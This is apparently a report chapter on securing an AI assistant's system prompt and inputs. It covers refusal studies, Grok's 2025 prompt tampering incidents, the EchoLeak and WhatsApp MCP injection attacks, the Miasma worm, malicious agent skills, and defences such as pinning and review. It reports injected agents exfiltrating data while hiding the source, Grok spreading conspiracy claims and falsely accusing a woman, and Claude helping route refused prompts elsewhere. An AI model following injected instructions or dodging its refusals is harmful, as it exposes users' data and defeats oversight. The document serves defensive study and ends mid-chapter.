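Anthropic also says that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange. This claim needs some qualification, because the prompt told the personas never to disclose that they were automated. But an honest companion app could include the same instruction to keep a story going for customers who know they are talking to software, so the prompt didn't reveal what the studio's customers believed.

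### How much the prompt changes refusals

These cases can't show how much difference the prompt made, because nobody ran the same requests without it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on the same requests with different system prompts. They used eight kinds of prompt, which emphasized behaviors such as refusing harmful requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. They wrote three versions of each kind at each of three levels of detail. The refusal tests used 400 harmful requests from one benchmark and 450 requests from another, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look dangerous.

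A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or simply more inclined to refuse everything. The researchers separated these explanations with two measures from signal detection theory. H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

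c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in that direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is close to the average, this shift would lower refusals from about 82% to 74% of unsafe requests and from about 7% to 4% of safe ones. More detailed prompts also made models more willing to refuse, but didn't reliably improve d′, which depended far more on the model than on the prompt. An operator can therefore change a model's willingness to refuse more easily than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, and a hostile operator only needs to reduce its willingness to refuse.

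The study probably understates what an attacker could do, because none of its prompts was hostile. Even those that stressed answering were meant for cases where answering was safe. Its evidence on the strongest models is also more limited, because the researchers tested three commercial ones on only 28 to 30 requests each. An AI judge classified the responses, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with its labels 69% of the time.

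xAI has tested hostile system prompts directly, and the results depend heavily on the test. The figures below come from the Grok 4 card, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). They show how often each model did something it should have refused.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful request, with a jailbreak in the system message | 1% | 0–2% | 0% |
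| Automated audit of agent tasks | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Automated audit with a system-prompt override | 16% | 20% | 32% |

In the audit, an automated tool builds detailed scenarios that pressure the model to misbehave. Adding the override did not change Grok 4's score, but it raised Grok 4.20's from 18% to 32%. The single-request test did not detect this problem. xAI describes the increase as a side effect of better instruction-following, which made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. The same improvement should also make the council's assistant more likely to follow its rule against giving legal advice.

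Operators can also loosen safeguards by accident. *Enmo Safety* (2026) added 1,500 to 2,000 characters of safety text to the system message. With the paper's full set of measures, prompt injection against GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 10% of the time instead of 18%, but the model completed 8.3% of harmful agent tasks instead of 4.2%. In earlier versions of the text, permissive clauses had affected risky requests as well. In another comparison, the added text raised refusals of harmless agent tasks from 42.3% to 61.5%. A provider that sees an operator's prompt producing more harmful output can't assume that the operator intended it.

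### How a provider can respond

The provider's first defence is the model's training. xAI trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests to refine which ones it refuses. The model is meant to follow the resulting rules whatever the system prompt contains. They work best against openly harmful requests. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent once the developer split the work into small tasks across later sessions.

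For Grok 4, xAI also put some of its defence in the system prompt. It found that including its refusal policy there greatly reduced harmful answers, and that adding a warning about jailbreak attacks protected against common jailbreaks. The model card doesn't cover what happens to this text when an API customer supplies a system prompt. Even if the model receives both, it may follow the attacker's instructions over xAI's.

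Classifiers avoid that competition because they are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs, and an operator can't switch them off by editing the system prompt. xAI used them on Grok 4 to reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the newer model has such filters on only some of the products and services that offer it.

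xAI reports results for its safeguards as a whole, so the classifiers' share is unknown. Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 0.04% of standard jailbreak attempts, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, a public set of tests, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. In a separate test of hacking tasks, the model complied with 6.9% of requests that could serve attack or defence and refused none of the harmless ones.

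Anthropic's experience shows that classifiers help in some cases but not others. Its classifiers limited a researcher planning experiments on bird flu to the company's weakest models, but mostly let through two projects on venoms and toxins. This was because the company had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, and these projects involved new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work. Stricter filters hinder legitimate scientists, since Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The company now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

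Monitoring a whole account can reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single exchange. One companion persona looks innocent, but thousands of them on apps that promise human matches look suspicious. This monitoring requires the provider to keep records, and some customers use services that promise to retain no data. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models used such a service to hide its requests. Providers therefore have to weigh honest customers' confidentiality against their own ability to investigate hostile ones.

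When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the customer to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can act against them together. Bans often don't last, and the operator of the virology platform regained access within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The platform's developer also built a system that sent more permissive models the biology prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code after the developer described the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

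Rate limits, the UK Code's example of a control under provision 6.2, have a similar weakness. Anthropic found that a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is an average of fewer than 900 a day per account, which a busy but legitimate chatbot might also produce. The campaign aimed to train a rival model, but someone testing jailbreaks could spread requests across accounts in the same way.

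Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic prevents new API accounts from changing the system prompt, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning in a multi-turn conversation. The company introduced this restriction to stop people from extracting the reasoning. The restriction also makes it harder to change the instructions partway through a conversation, but it doesn't stop an attacker from starting one with a hostile system prompt.

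Stolen API keys defeat much of this, because the attacker's activity appears to come from an honest customer. A hacktivist targeting European political parties and media ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Some thieves obtained keys through prompt injection attacks on software that companies use to connect to AI models. Prompt injection against an honest operator can therefore let an attacker write system prompts at that operator's expense.

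### When the attacker runs the model

Apart from training, all these defences require a provider between the customer and the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware, where no provider can ban them or impose a classifier. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which cut off further engineering help, but the finished platform kept working because it ran on local models.

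The attacker can also remove the model's safety training by editing its parameters to suppress refusals. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models edited this way generally refused the fewest harmful requests, but unedited models with access to outside information came close, and some small ones matched them. An attacker may therefore get much of the effect without editing the model. The researchers think instructions to search, fetch and summarise lead a model to concentrate on finishing the task.

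A voluntary security code can do little about this attacker, who has no reason to follow it. Provision 6.2 covers Developers that offer an external API, and a downloaded model doesn't need one. The UK Code requires a Developer to test a model's security before release, but those tests can't prevent someone from altering the model later. The Code also excludes misuse from its scope.

The Code is more useful to honest organisations. If the council ran an open-weight model on its own servers, perhaps to keep residents' data in-house, it would lose the provider's classifiers and monitoring too, and would have to check inputs and monitor logs itself. If it stays with a commercial provider, it should protect its API key as carefully as any other password to a live system. Anyone who finds the key in a public code repository can write a new system prompt and run it on the council's account.

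## Unauthorised changes to a live system prompt: Grok in 2025

Someone who can edit a live system prompt can do as much harm as a thief who uses a stolen API key to write a new one. xAI reported two such edits to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, in the first half of 2025. Those edits, and a change to the surrounding code in July, altered what Grok told the public on the social network X.

### February: an instruction to ignore sources

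Days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and what instructions it was following. In an archived conversation described by Euronews (2025), Grok revealed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. It still named Musk as "a notable contender", so the instruction only partly worked.

xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports his claims that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. She describes the block as brief, but gives no start time. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read the prompt. Users did catch the edit, but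 only after it had gone live.

### May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an employee whom xAI did not name changed the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies about baseball and video games. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Because the replies made nearly identical points, she concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and that it was appearing far more often than intended.

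According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that it lasted a few hours. xAI restored the earlier prompt and published an explanation late on 15 May. It admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

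Also on 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The unauthorised edit may not fully explain this, because the prompt that xAI published that day, after the fix, still included an approved instruction to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority.

### July: old instructions in new code

The July failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on the 7th, when xAI updated code upstream of the bot. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly added instructions that should no longer have been in use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. KEYT reported that users could still talk to Grok privately.

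By then Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It had also accused a woman in a video of celebrating children's deaths in recent Texas floods, and tagged an X account as hers. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that what appears to be the same video was online by 2021, and that the account seems to have no connection to her.

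xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One line told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. Musk similarly said that Grok had been too compliant with users, although Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

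### Changing behaviour without touching the weights

Companies closely guard a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but neither the May edit nor the July update changed Grok's weights. The software sends the system prompt to the model with every call, so a new instruction can take effect from the next reply. In May an employee changed the system prompt itself, while in July the code that prepared Grok's input added text that should not have been there.

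An outsider may be able to make the same kind of change. In February 2026 an automated agent built by CodeWall, a company that sells security testing, broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes a database flaw that let the agent write as well as read. Lilli's system prompts were in that database, so an attacker could have rewritten them with one command, without a software release. CodeWall says that it only verified the flaw and that McKinsey closed the exposed entry points the day after receiving its report. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone had accessed client data, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

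CodeWall adds that a modified prompt leaves no log trail, but a database can record who changed an entry and when if the operator has turned that feature on.

### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

xAI partly kept its promise to publish Grok's system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) lists xAI as regularly releasing the full text. But Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July failure had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically on release. Willison also noted that when xAI later released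 the code of its programming tool Grok Build, it included the system prompt but no record of earlier versions.

It is harder to tell whether xAI tightened its reviews. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked which checks the company had introduced after May. Even a strict review of the prompt file could have missed the July change, which came through other code.

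If the monitoring team existed by July, it was too slow. xAI saw the problem in the morning, but the update stayed live until mid-afternoon Pacific time.

### Later incidents

Grok had further problems in 2026, but the reported causes were different. In March, X investigated racist posts that Grok had generated in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). In August, Grok falsely accused Musk and then blamed a prompt-injection glitch, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A chatbot's account of its own errors is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the cause was text injected by someone else, and version control of the system prompt would not have helped.

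The closest parallel at another company is an approved edit by Anthropic, which added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026 to make the agent's messages shorter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

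### Change control for prompts

Software teams have long used change control to catch bad edits before release or to undo them quickly afterwards. DSIT included some of the usual controls in the UK Code.

| Control | Position in the UK Code | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Required for assets in general, recommended for system prompts by name | 5.2, 8.3 |
| Approval by a second person | Omitted | None |
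| Staged release | Omitted; the closest provision recommends helping operators to evaluate model changes, for example through previews | 11.3 |
| Retesting after an edit | Recommended for major updates | 11.2 |
| Rollback | Recovery plan required, ability to restore a known good state recommended | 6.5, 5.3.1 |

A version history would have shown the February and May edits, as long as nobody could change the live prompt by another route. It might have missed the July problem, because the faulty text came from elsewhere in the code. So the council should also record the complete instructions that its software sends to the model. The software could compute a fingerprint of that text for each call and raise an alarm if the fingerprint doesn't match that of an approved version.

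The most serious omission is approval by a second person, since the February edit went live on one employee's judgement. But xAI already had a review process in May, and somebody got around it, so a written rule is not enough. The release system has to reject any prompt that a second person has not approved. Someone with direct write access to the database, as at McKinsey, could still bypass that check unless the software also verified the approval each time it loaded the prompt.

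Reviewers can also approve a harmful line in good faith. Anyone would have questioned the February instruction, but the July lines about tone and engagement look like ordinary style advice. Retesting matters for this reason, and it is unfortunate that the Code limits it to "major" updates. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The council could keep a few dozen test questions, including contested applications and attempts to get legal advice, and run them after each edit. The questions should cover more than the edit was meant to affect, because Anthropic's first tests missed the damage.

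In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new prompt first. This would probably have exposed the May edit, since users would quickly notice replies about South Africa to questions about baseball. Subtler faults take longer to notice. Anthropic found early complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Claude Code also had two other faults that spring. Anthropic has since added gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

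Rollback works best when staff restore the last good version first and look for the cause afterwards. xAI could have done this on the morning of 8 July without knowing which lines were at fault. However, restoring the prompt doesn't undo what the model has already done. X deleted many of Grok's posts, but the council would have to recheck every application its assistant had validated under the wrong instructions.

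### Extracting hidden prompts

Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, but they often leak. The papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed report high success rates for extracting prompts. The review doesn't combine these rates into one figure, and an average would be a poor guide to any particular product because success depends on the model, the defences and the number of attempts. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes what it describes as complete instructions for GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro. It shows that recent prompts leak, but not how many extraction attempts failed.

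An extracted prompt may not be genuine either. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison first thought this was a deliberate block, then added that it might be a display fault. When another user obtained a prompt, Willison warned that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

### Whether to publish

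Neumann and colleagues say companies keep prompts secret to protect proprietary information, to make prompt injection harder and to preserve safety constraints. The commercial reason is the strongest for a firm whose product is little more than a well-written prompt. The security reasons are weaker because a determined attacker can probably extract the prompt anyway, though secrecy makes this somewhat harder and may stop a casual attacker.

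The February incident is the best argument for publishing system prompts, since users found the bad instruction by reading the prompt. Publication also lets outsiders examine fixes, such as one Willison found in xAI's repository in July 2025. The change was meant to stop Grok from giving its surname as Hitler, and it instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

Published prompts can be incomplete, though. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes. But the Future of Life Institute notes that they don't cover the API and that Willison found the tool descriptions missing. In November 2025 the institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again called Anthropic's openness industry-leading.

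Even a complete system prompt doesn't fully explain a model's behaviour. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. But Euronews had found that Grok readily named Musk in early March, and a model's answers can vary between attempts, so the suspicion remains unproven.

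The Code allows the council to publish its system prompt or keep it secret, but the case for publishing is stronger. Residents have a legitimate interest in knowing the rules the assistant applies to their applications, and the council has no product to protect. Publishing would make the consultant's attack only slightly easier.

### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

The council should write its prompt on the assumption that others will read it, even if it doesn't publish it. The model processes the whole prompt and can reproduce any part of it. An instruction to keep a password secret makes disclosure less likely but can't prevent it. Anyone who extracts the password can log in to the planning system directly, bypassing the assistant and its safeguards. The council should instead keep the password in the software that carries out the model's tool calls, and out of the model's input.

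Access rules should also be enforced by software. If the prompt says that only planning officers may see objectors' phone numbers, a resident who reads it learns to claim to be an officer, and the model can't check. The software should check who has logged in before it fetches the numbers, so that a resident's session never contains them. The prompt can still mention the rule so that the assistant can explain why it has no numbers to give, but reading or deleting that sentence wouldn't give anyone access.

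## Third-party text that agents take as instructions

Even if a council keeps passwords out of its system prompt and controls every edit to it, its assistant may still act on text that an outsider wrote. The harm that text can do depends largely on where the software puts it. The model receives an email as material to read, but it receives a tool description alongside the operator's own rules. A configuration file for a coding agent can start a program before the model reads anything.

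### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending the employee one email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from Aim's published account.

The email read like ordinary business correspondence, with a request that seemed meant for the person who received it. This wording got past the classifier Microsoft used to detect prompt injection in incoming text. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a work question. Copilot then retrieved it along with internal documents while searching for relevant material. It followed the email's instructions, put confidential details from those documents into a web address in its answer, and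 did not mention the email.

Copilot's software removed links to outside sites but missed links in a less common format. The employee would still have to click a link, so Aim used the address of an image, which the employee's app would load automatically. The app accepted images only from an approved list of domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. The confidential details therefore left through Microsoft's own service, and the employee saw at most a broken image.

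Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the only known attackers were Aim's researchers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, that also began with an email but required the victim to click a link.

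Several controls could have stopped EchoLeak. The classifier was the least dependable, because it judged an email's wording, which an attacker can keep changing. The link filter and the approved list were ordinary software rules with gaps. If the app had refused to load any image whose address the model had written, the data could not have left without a click, whatever Copilot generated. Reddy and Gujral also recommend separating outside emails from internal documents in the model's input, although Copilot might then miss relevant messages.

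Controls on the employee's computer don't cover every product. Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, but there the request carrying the data came from the service's own servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's browsers and computers could have missed it. The planning assistant could leak data in the same two ways, through images in its answers and through any server-side tool that can fetch a web address, and both need to be blocked.

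### A tool description that changed after approval

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a list of tools, each with a description. The model processes every description, including those of tools it never uses.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker could take advantage of this. Invariant sells security software for agents, and the attack was a demonstration with no real victims. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to a second server they controlled. Their server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool.

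The second time the server started, it supplied a different tool description. The new text contained instructions to change the recipient of WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and add the user's earlier chats. Some agent programs displayed a tool's description at installation but did not notify users when it changed. The agent followed the new instructions and sent out the chat history it had already loaded.

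The agent never called the fact tool, and the attacker's server never contacted the WhatsApp server. Isolating the attacker's code would therefore not have stopped the attack. WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop it either, because the agent was sending messages from the user's own account.

Cursor, the coding program used in the demonstration, asked the user to confirm each message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, with the stolen chats out of sight to the right. Many people rely on contact names and wouldn't notice a wrong number. It would have been better to stop the attack when the server started for the second time. Cursor could have compared the new description with the approved one and refused to load it because it had changed. That comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether the new wording is malicious.

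Invariant then tried the attack without a hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. This also worked, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder and had to adapt the text to its surroundings. They suggest that models may give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions, as the *Model Spec* says they should. Invariant published no success rates, so this is only weak evidence of a difference.

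The supplier of the council's planning-register connector could do the same by providing an honest description for the initial checks and replacing it a month later.

### Configuration files that started a worm

Coding agents load configuration files from the folder they work in. Some contain instructions for the model, like the CLAUDE.md file that held an extortionist's cover story. Others contain settings for the surrounding software, including commands to run when a session starts. Developers usually share these files with the code, so someone who can add a file to a project may influence the agents of everyone who works on it.

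In June 2026 Miasma, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), used both types of file. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes it in detail. SafeDep sells protection against such attacks, but others can check the files' fingerprints and the partial list of affected projects that it published.

On 3 June an automated script took 49 seconds to add the same files to five of one developer's projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The script labelled the change as a routine update. One file contained the malware, and the others started it through five routes: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, the code editor VS Code and the project's test command.

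Downloading a copy of a project was safe, but opening the folder in one of these tools could start the malware. The malware searched for passwords and access tokens, uploaded them to public pages on GitHub, and used stolen tokens to add its files to more projects.

Of the five routes, only the one through Cursor was a prompt injection. It used a project rule, included in every conversation, that described running the malware as a required setup step. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the attackers used a setting that runs a command at the start of a session. The model plays no part in running this command, so training it to resist injections would not have helped.

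SafeDep found 123 repositories (project folders hosted on GitHub) with the telltale settings for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The true number was probably higher, because GitHub's search doesn't cover every branch. One of the 123 was Microsoft's durabletask, where the attackers backdated their change to 2020. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity linked this change to a contributor's account that attackers had already used against the project in May. StepSecurity could not rule out that the attackers had faked the contributor's name this time.

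The best-known figure from the incident, 73 compromised Microsoft repositories, is less certain, and the number that contained the worm may be much smaller. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds on 5 June, and Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) states that the worm had compromised all of them. But OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which lists the repositories, calls the connection to Miasma circumstantial and attributes the speed of the shutdown to GitHub's automated enforcement. Microsoft said it had removed the repositories while investigating "potential malicious content" and had restored them all after review.

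Related malware also changes settings outside any single project. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes a version that searches a developer's home folder for the settings of AI coding tools and adds a command that runs in every session. It leaves existing commands in place, so the developer's setup keeps working. For tools that use written instruction files, it adds text directing the model to run the malware without telling the user. Tenable sells security products too. According to Dataminr, another security vendor, on 9 June someone published what they claimed was the full Miasma toolkit, with versions for 15 coding agents, which other criminals can now reuse.

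SafeDep could not confirm how the attackers first got in, but the evidence points to a stolen access token that let them write directly to the projects. A GitHub rule requiring a second person to approve every change would have blocked a script using one developer's token. The coding tools could also have prompted developers to approve any new startup command before running it.

A worm like this could reach the council through the contractor who maintains its planning assistant. If the contractor opened an infected project, the worm could steal a token for the council's repository. The attacker could then edit the assistant's system prompt without sending the assistant a message.

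### Why an email has less authority

EchoLeak's email could affect Copilot only when Copilot's search retrieved it, and a well-trained model should treat an email as information. Tool descriptions are harder to defend against because the model has to follow them to some extent to use the tools, so a provider can't simply train it to ignore them. The software also loads them in every session, often next to the operator's rules, and a user who approved the original text may never see a later version.

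Tenable argues that configuration files combine three kinds of trust. Developers regard them as harmless settings, the software automatically runs the commands in them, and the model treats their text as authoritative. Software doesn't execute tool descriptions, but an agent with powerful tools can do much of the same damage by following them.

Emails are much easier to deliver, though, because anyone can write to the council, while changing a tool description requires supplying the tool or breaking into the supplier's systems. The council will probably face many more attempts through applicants' documents, but each attack that succeeds through a supplier will probably do more damage.

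### How common the attacks are

The best counts are for skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that people install so an agent can do a particular task. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious. It identified 632 vulnerabilities in the malicious skills, which typically combined several techniques.

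Other figures are far higher. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported hundreds of malicious skills for the personal agent OpenClaw. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco, which sells security products, put the number of malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, at more than 800, or about 20% of everything there.

These numbers are compatible. If 800 skills made up a fifth of ClawHub, the marketplace held only about 4,000 at the time, and a few busy attackers could fill a large part of it. The 0.16% figure covers several registries and includes only skills whose malicious behaviour the researchers confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also found signs of a few large campaigns. Of the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub, 607 required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before doing an apparently useful task.

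Most of these attackers had the same goals as ordinary malware authors. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) identified 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless cover story. The two main types stole credentials or installed malware, and 34 of the 82 were installers. Attacks that rely mainly on the model's obedience seem to be rarer, but *MalSkillBench* describes two skills that used their text to redefine the agent's identity and goals.

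Screening has helped somewhat. After the reports in February, ClawHub began scanning skills and blocking those the scans flagged. Unit 42, the research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills there between February and May. ClawHub removed them after Unit 42 reported them.

A skill can also be dangerous without malicious intent. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) distinguishes skills designed to cause harm from skills that give an agent too much authority. It cites a study by Nöther and colleagues in which most of 473 popular skills had some configuration that led to a malicious action. The researchers searched for such configurations, so their result doesn't describe a normal installation. But it suggests that a council shouldn't treat a clean malware scan as proof that a skill is safe.

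All these figures count skills, not victims, so a skill that nobody installed counts as much as a popular one. They also leave out emails and tool descriptions. They show that criminals regularly use skills to attack agents and that the danger varies greatly between marketplaces and over time, but the council couldn't use them to calculate its own risk.

### Pinning and signing

Software teams already have ways to control code from outside suppliers, and these also work for instructions, with some adjustments. Principle 7 of the UK Code covers supply chains in general terms.

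Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a component. The software checks that version's hash, the same kind of fingerprint that can reveal a changed system prompt. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, recommends pinning MCP servers so that a switched tool needs new approval. But this would probably have missed Invariant's attack, because the server's code contained the switch from the start. The package's hash could stay the same while the tool's description changed. The council's software should therefore also hash the description it receives each time it connects.

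A pin doesn't cover instructions that an agent downloads later. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security firm placed a harmless-looking skill in popular marketplaces in June 2026. The skill directed agents to a web address for further instructions. After it passed the marketplaces' checks, the firm replaced the text at that address. The firm sells security products, and Hoppe separates its claims from what he could verify. The council could avoid this problem by accepting only skills that contain all their instructions.

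The software also has to enforce the pin correctly. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin, but none checked that the code they received matched it.

A digital signature shows who published a version and whether anyone has changed it since. This protects against tampering after publication but not against an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account. According to Tenable, Miasma produced malicious packages with valid certificates at a high level of SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was built. The certificates were genuine because the attackers had a developer's stolen credentials. The council should require signatures where suppliers offer them, but it still needs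 to check what it is installing.

### Approval, allow lists and review

When a tool's description changes, the software should block the tool until someone approves the new text. PolicyLayer recommends showing the full description, because many programs display only part of it and the person approving the tool may not see all of its instructions. Highlighting the changes would also help, since people tend to approve long, familiar text without reading it. At the council, a developer should approve the new text, because a resident asking about an extension can't judge a change in the planning register's connector.

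An allow list, which limits an agent to approved tools and suppliers, works only if its entries are specific enough. On 29 October 2026, a malicious version of the Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace under the real extension's name. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that no more than 5,000 users were affected, and *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the extension was available for about 11 hours. An allow list would have blocked the malicious version if it identified approved extensions by hash, but not if it identified them by name.

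The council also has to consider what each approved item can do. Microsoft had good reason to trust its own Teams domain, but EchoLeak worked because a service on that domain would fetch content from any address on the internet.

Tenable recommends the same review for configuration and instruction files as for code, but SafeDep notes that most review processes ignore the folders that hold agent settings. The second-person approval that protects the system prompt should cover these files too, and automated checks should compare their hashes with the approved ones before an agent runs.

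Review inside the council doesn't protect a contractor who downloads someone else's project. SafeDep advises checking for unexpected agent and editor files before opening the project folder. The contractor could also open unfamiliar projects on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or tokens. Instruction files can also turn up outside projects. In October the security company Forever Security described one that an attacker had placed in a Downloads folder to get Codex to install a malicious package.

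AI tools can help with these reviews, but attackers have found a way to interfere with the tools. Tenable found malware wrapped in requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. An AI scanner may refuse to process such a file, and a poorly designed system could record the refusal as a clean result. Tenable recommends treating a refusal as a warning and sending the file to a scanner that doesn't use AI.

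All these controls work only if the council can inspect a text before its assistant uses it, or at least recognise the approved version. The council can reasonably do this for a connector or a settings file, but applicants' letters and drawings are new every time. It can't approve them in advance, and the assistant has to read them to do its job.

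## Training models to rank instructions by source

The council's assistant has to read applicants' letters without following instructions in them. Providers train models to do this using an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The training works much better for some conflicts between instructions than for others. It can also give more power to whoever writes the system prompt.

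### The original proposal

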